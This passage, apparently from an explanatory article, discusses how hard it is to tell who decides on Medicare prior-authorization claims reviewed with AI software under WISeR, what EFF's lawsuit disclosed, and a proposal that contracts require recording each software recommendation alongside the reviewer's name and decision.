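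It is also hard to establish who made a given decision. Friese says that a clinician makes the final decision. An engineer at one of the companies anonymously claimed to Think Global Health that CMS employees make it. According to GAO, Medicare's regional contractors approve or deny claims based on the company's decision. When Think Global Health asked for data on refusals, the companies in Oklahoma and Texas both referred the outlet to CMS, which did not reply.

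Supporters of delegation can argue that responsibility was no clearer when doctors chose among dialysis patients without a written rule, and that software at least leaves records. EFF's lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages on WISeR within a year of its launch, while no lawsuit could recover most of the choices doctors made in 2020. Those pages include contracts, complaints and counts of refusals, but leave important questions about how the companies' AI systems work unanswered. A contract could require each company to keep the software's recommendation and the reviewer's name and decision for every request, so that a patient or an auditor could see who decided what.
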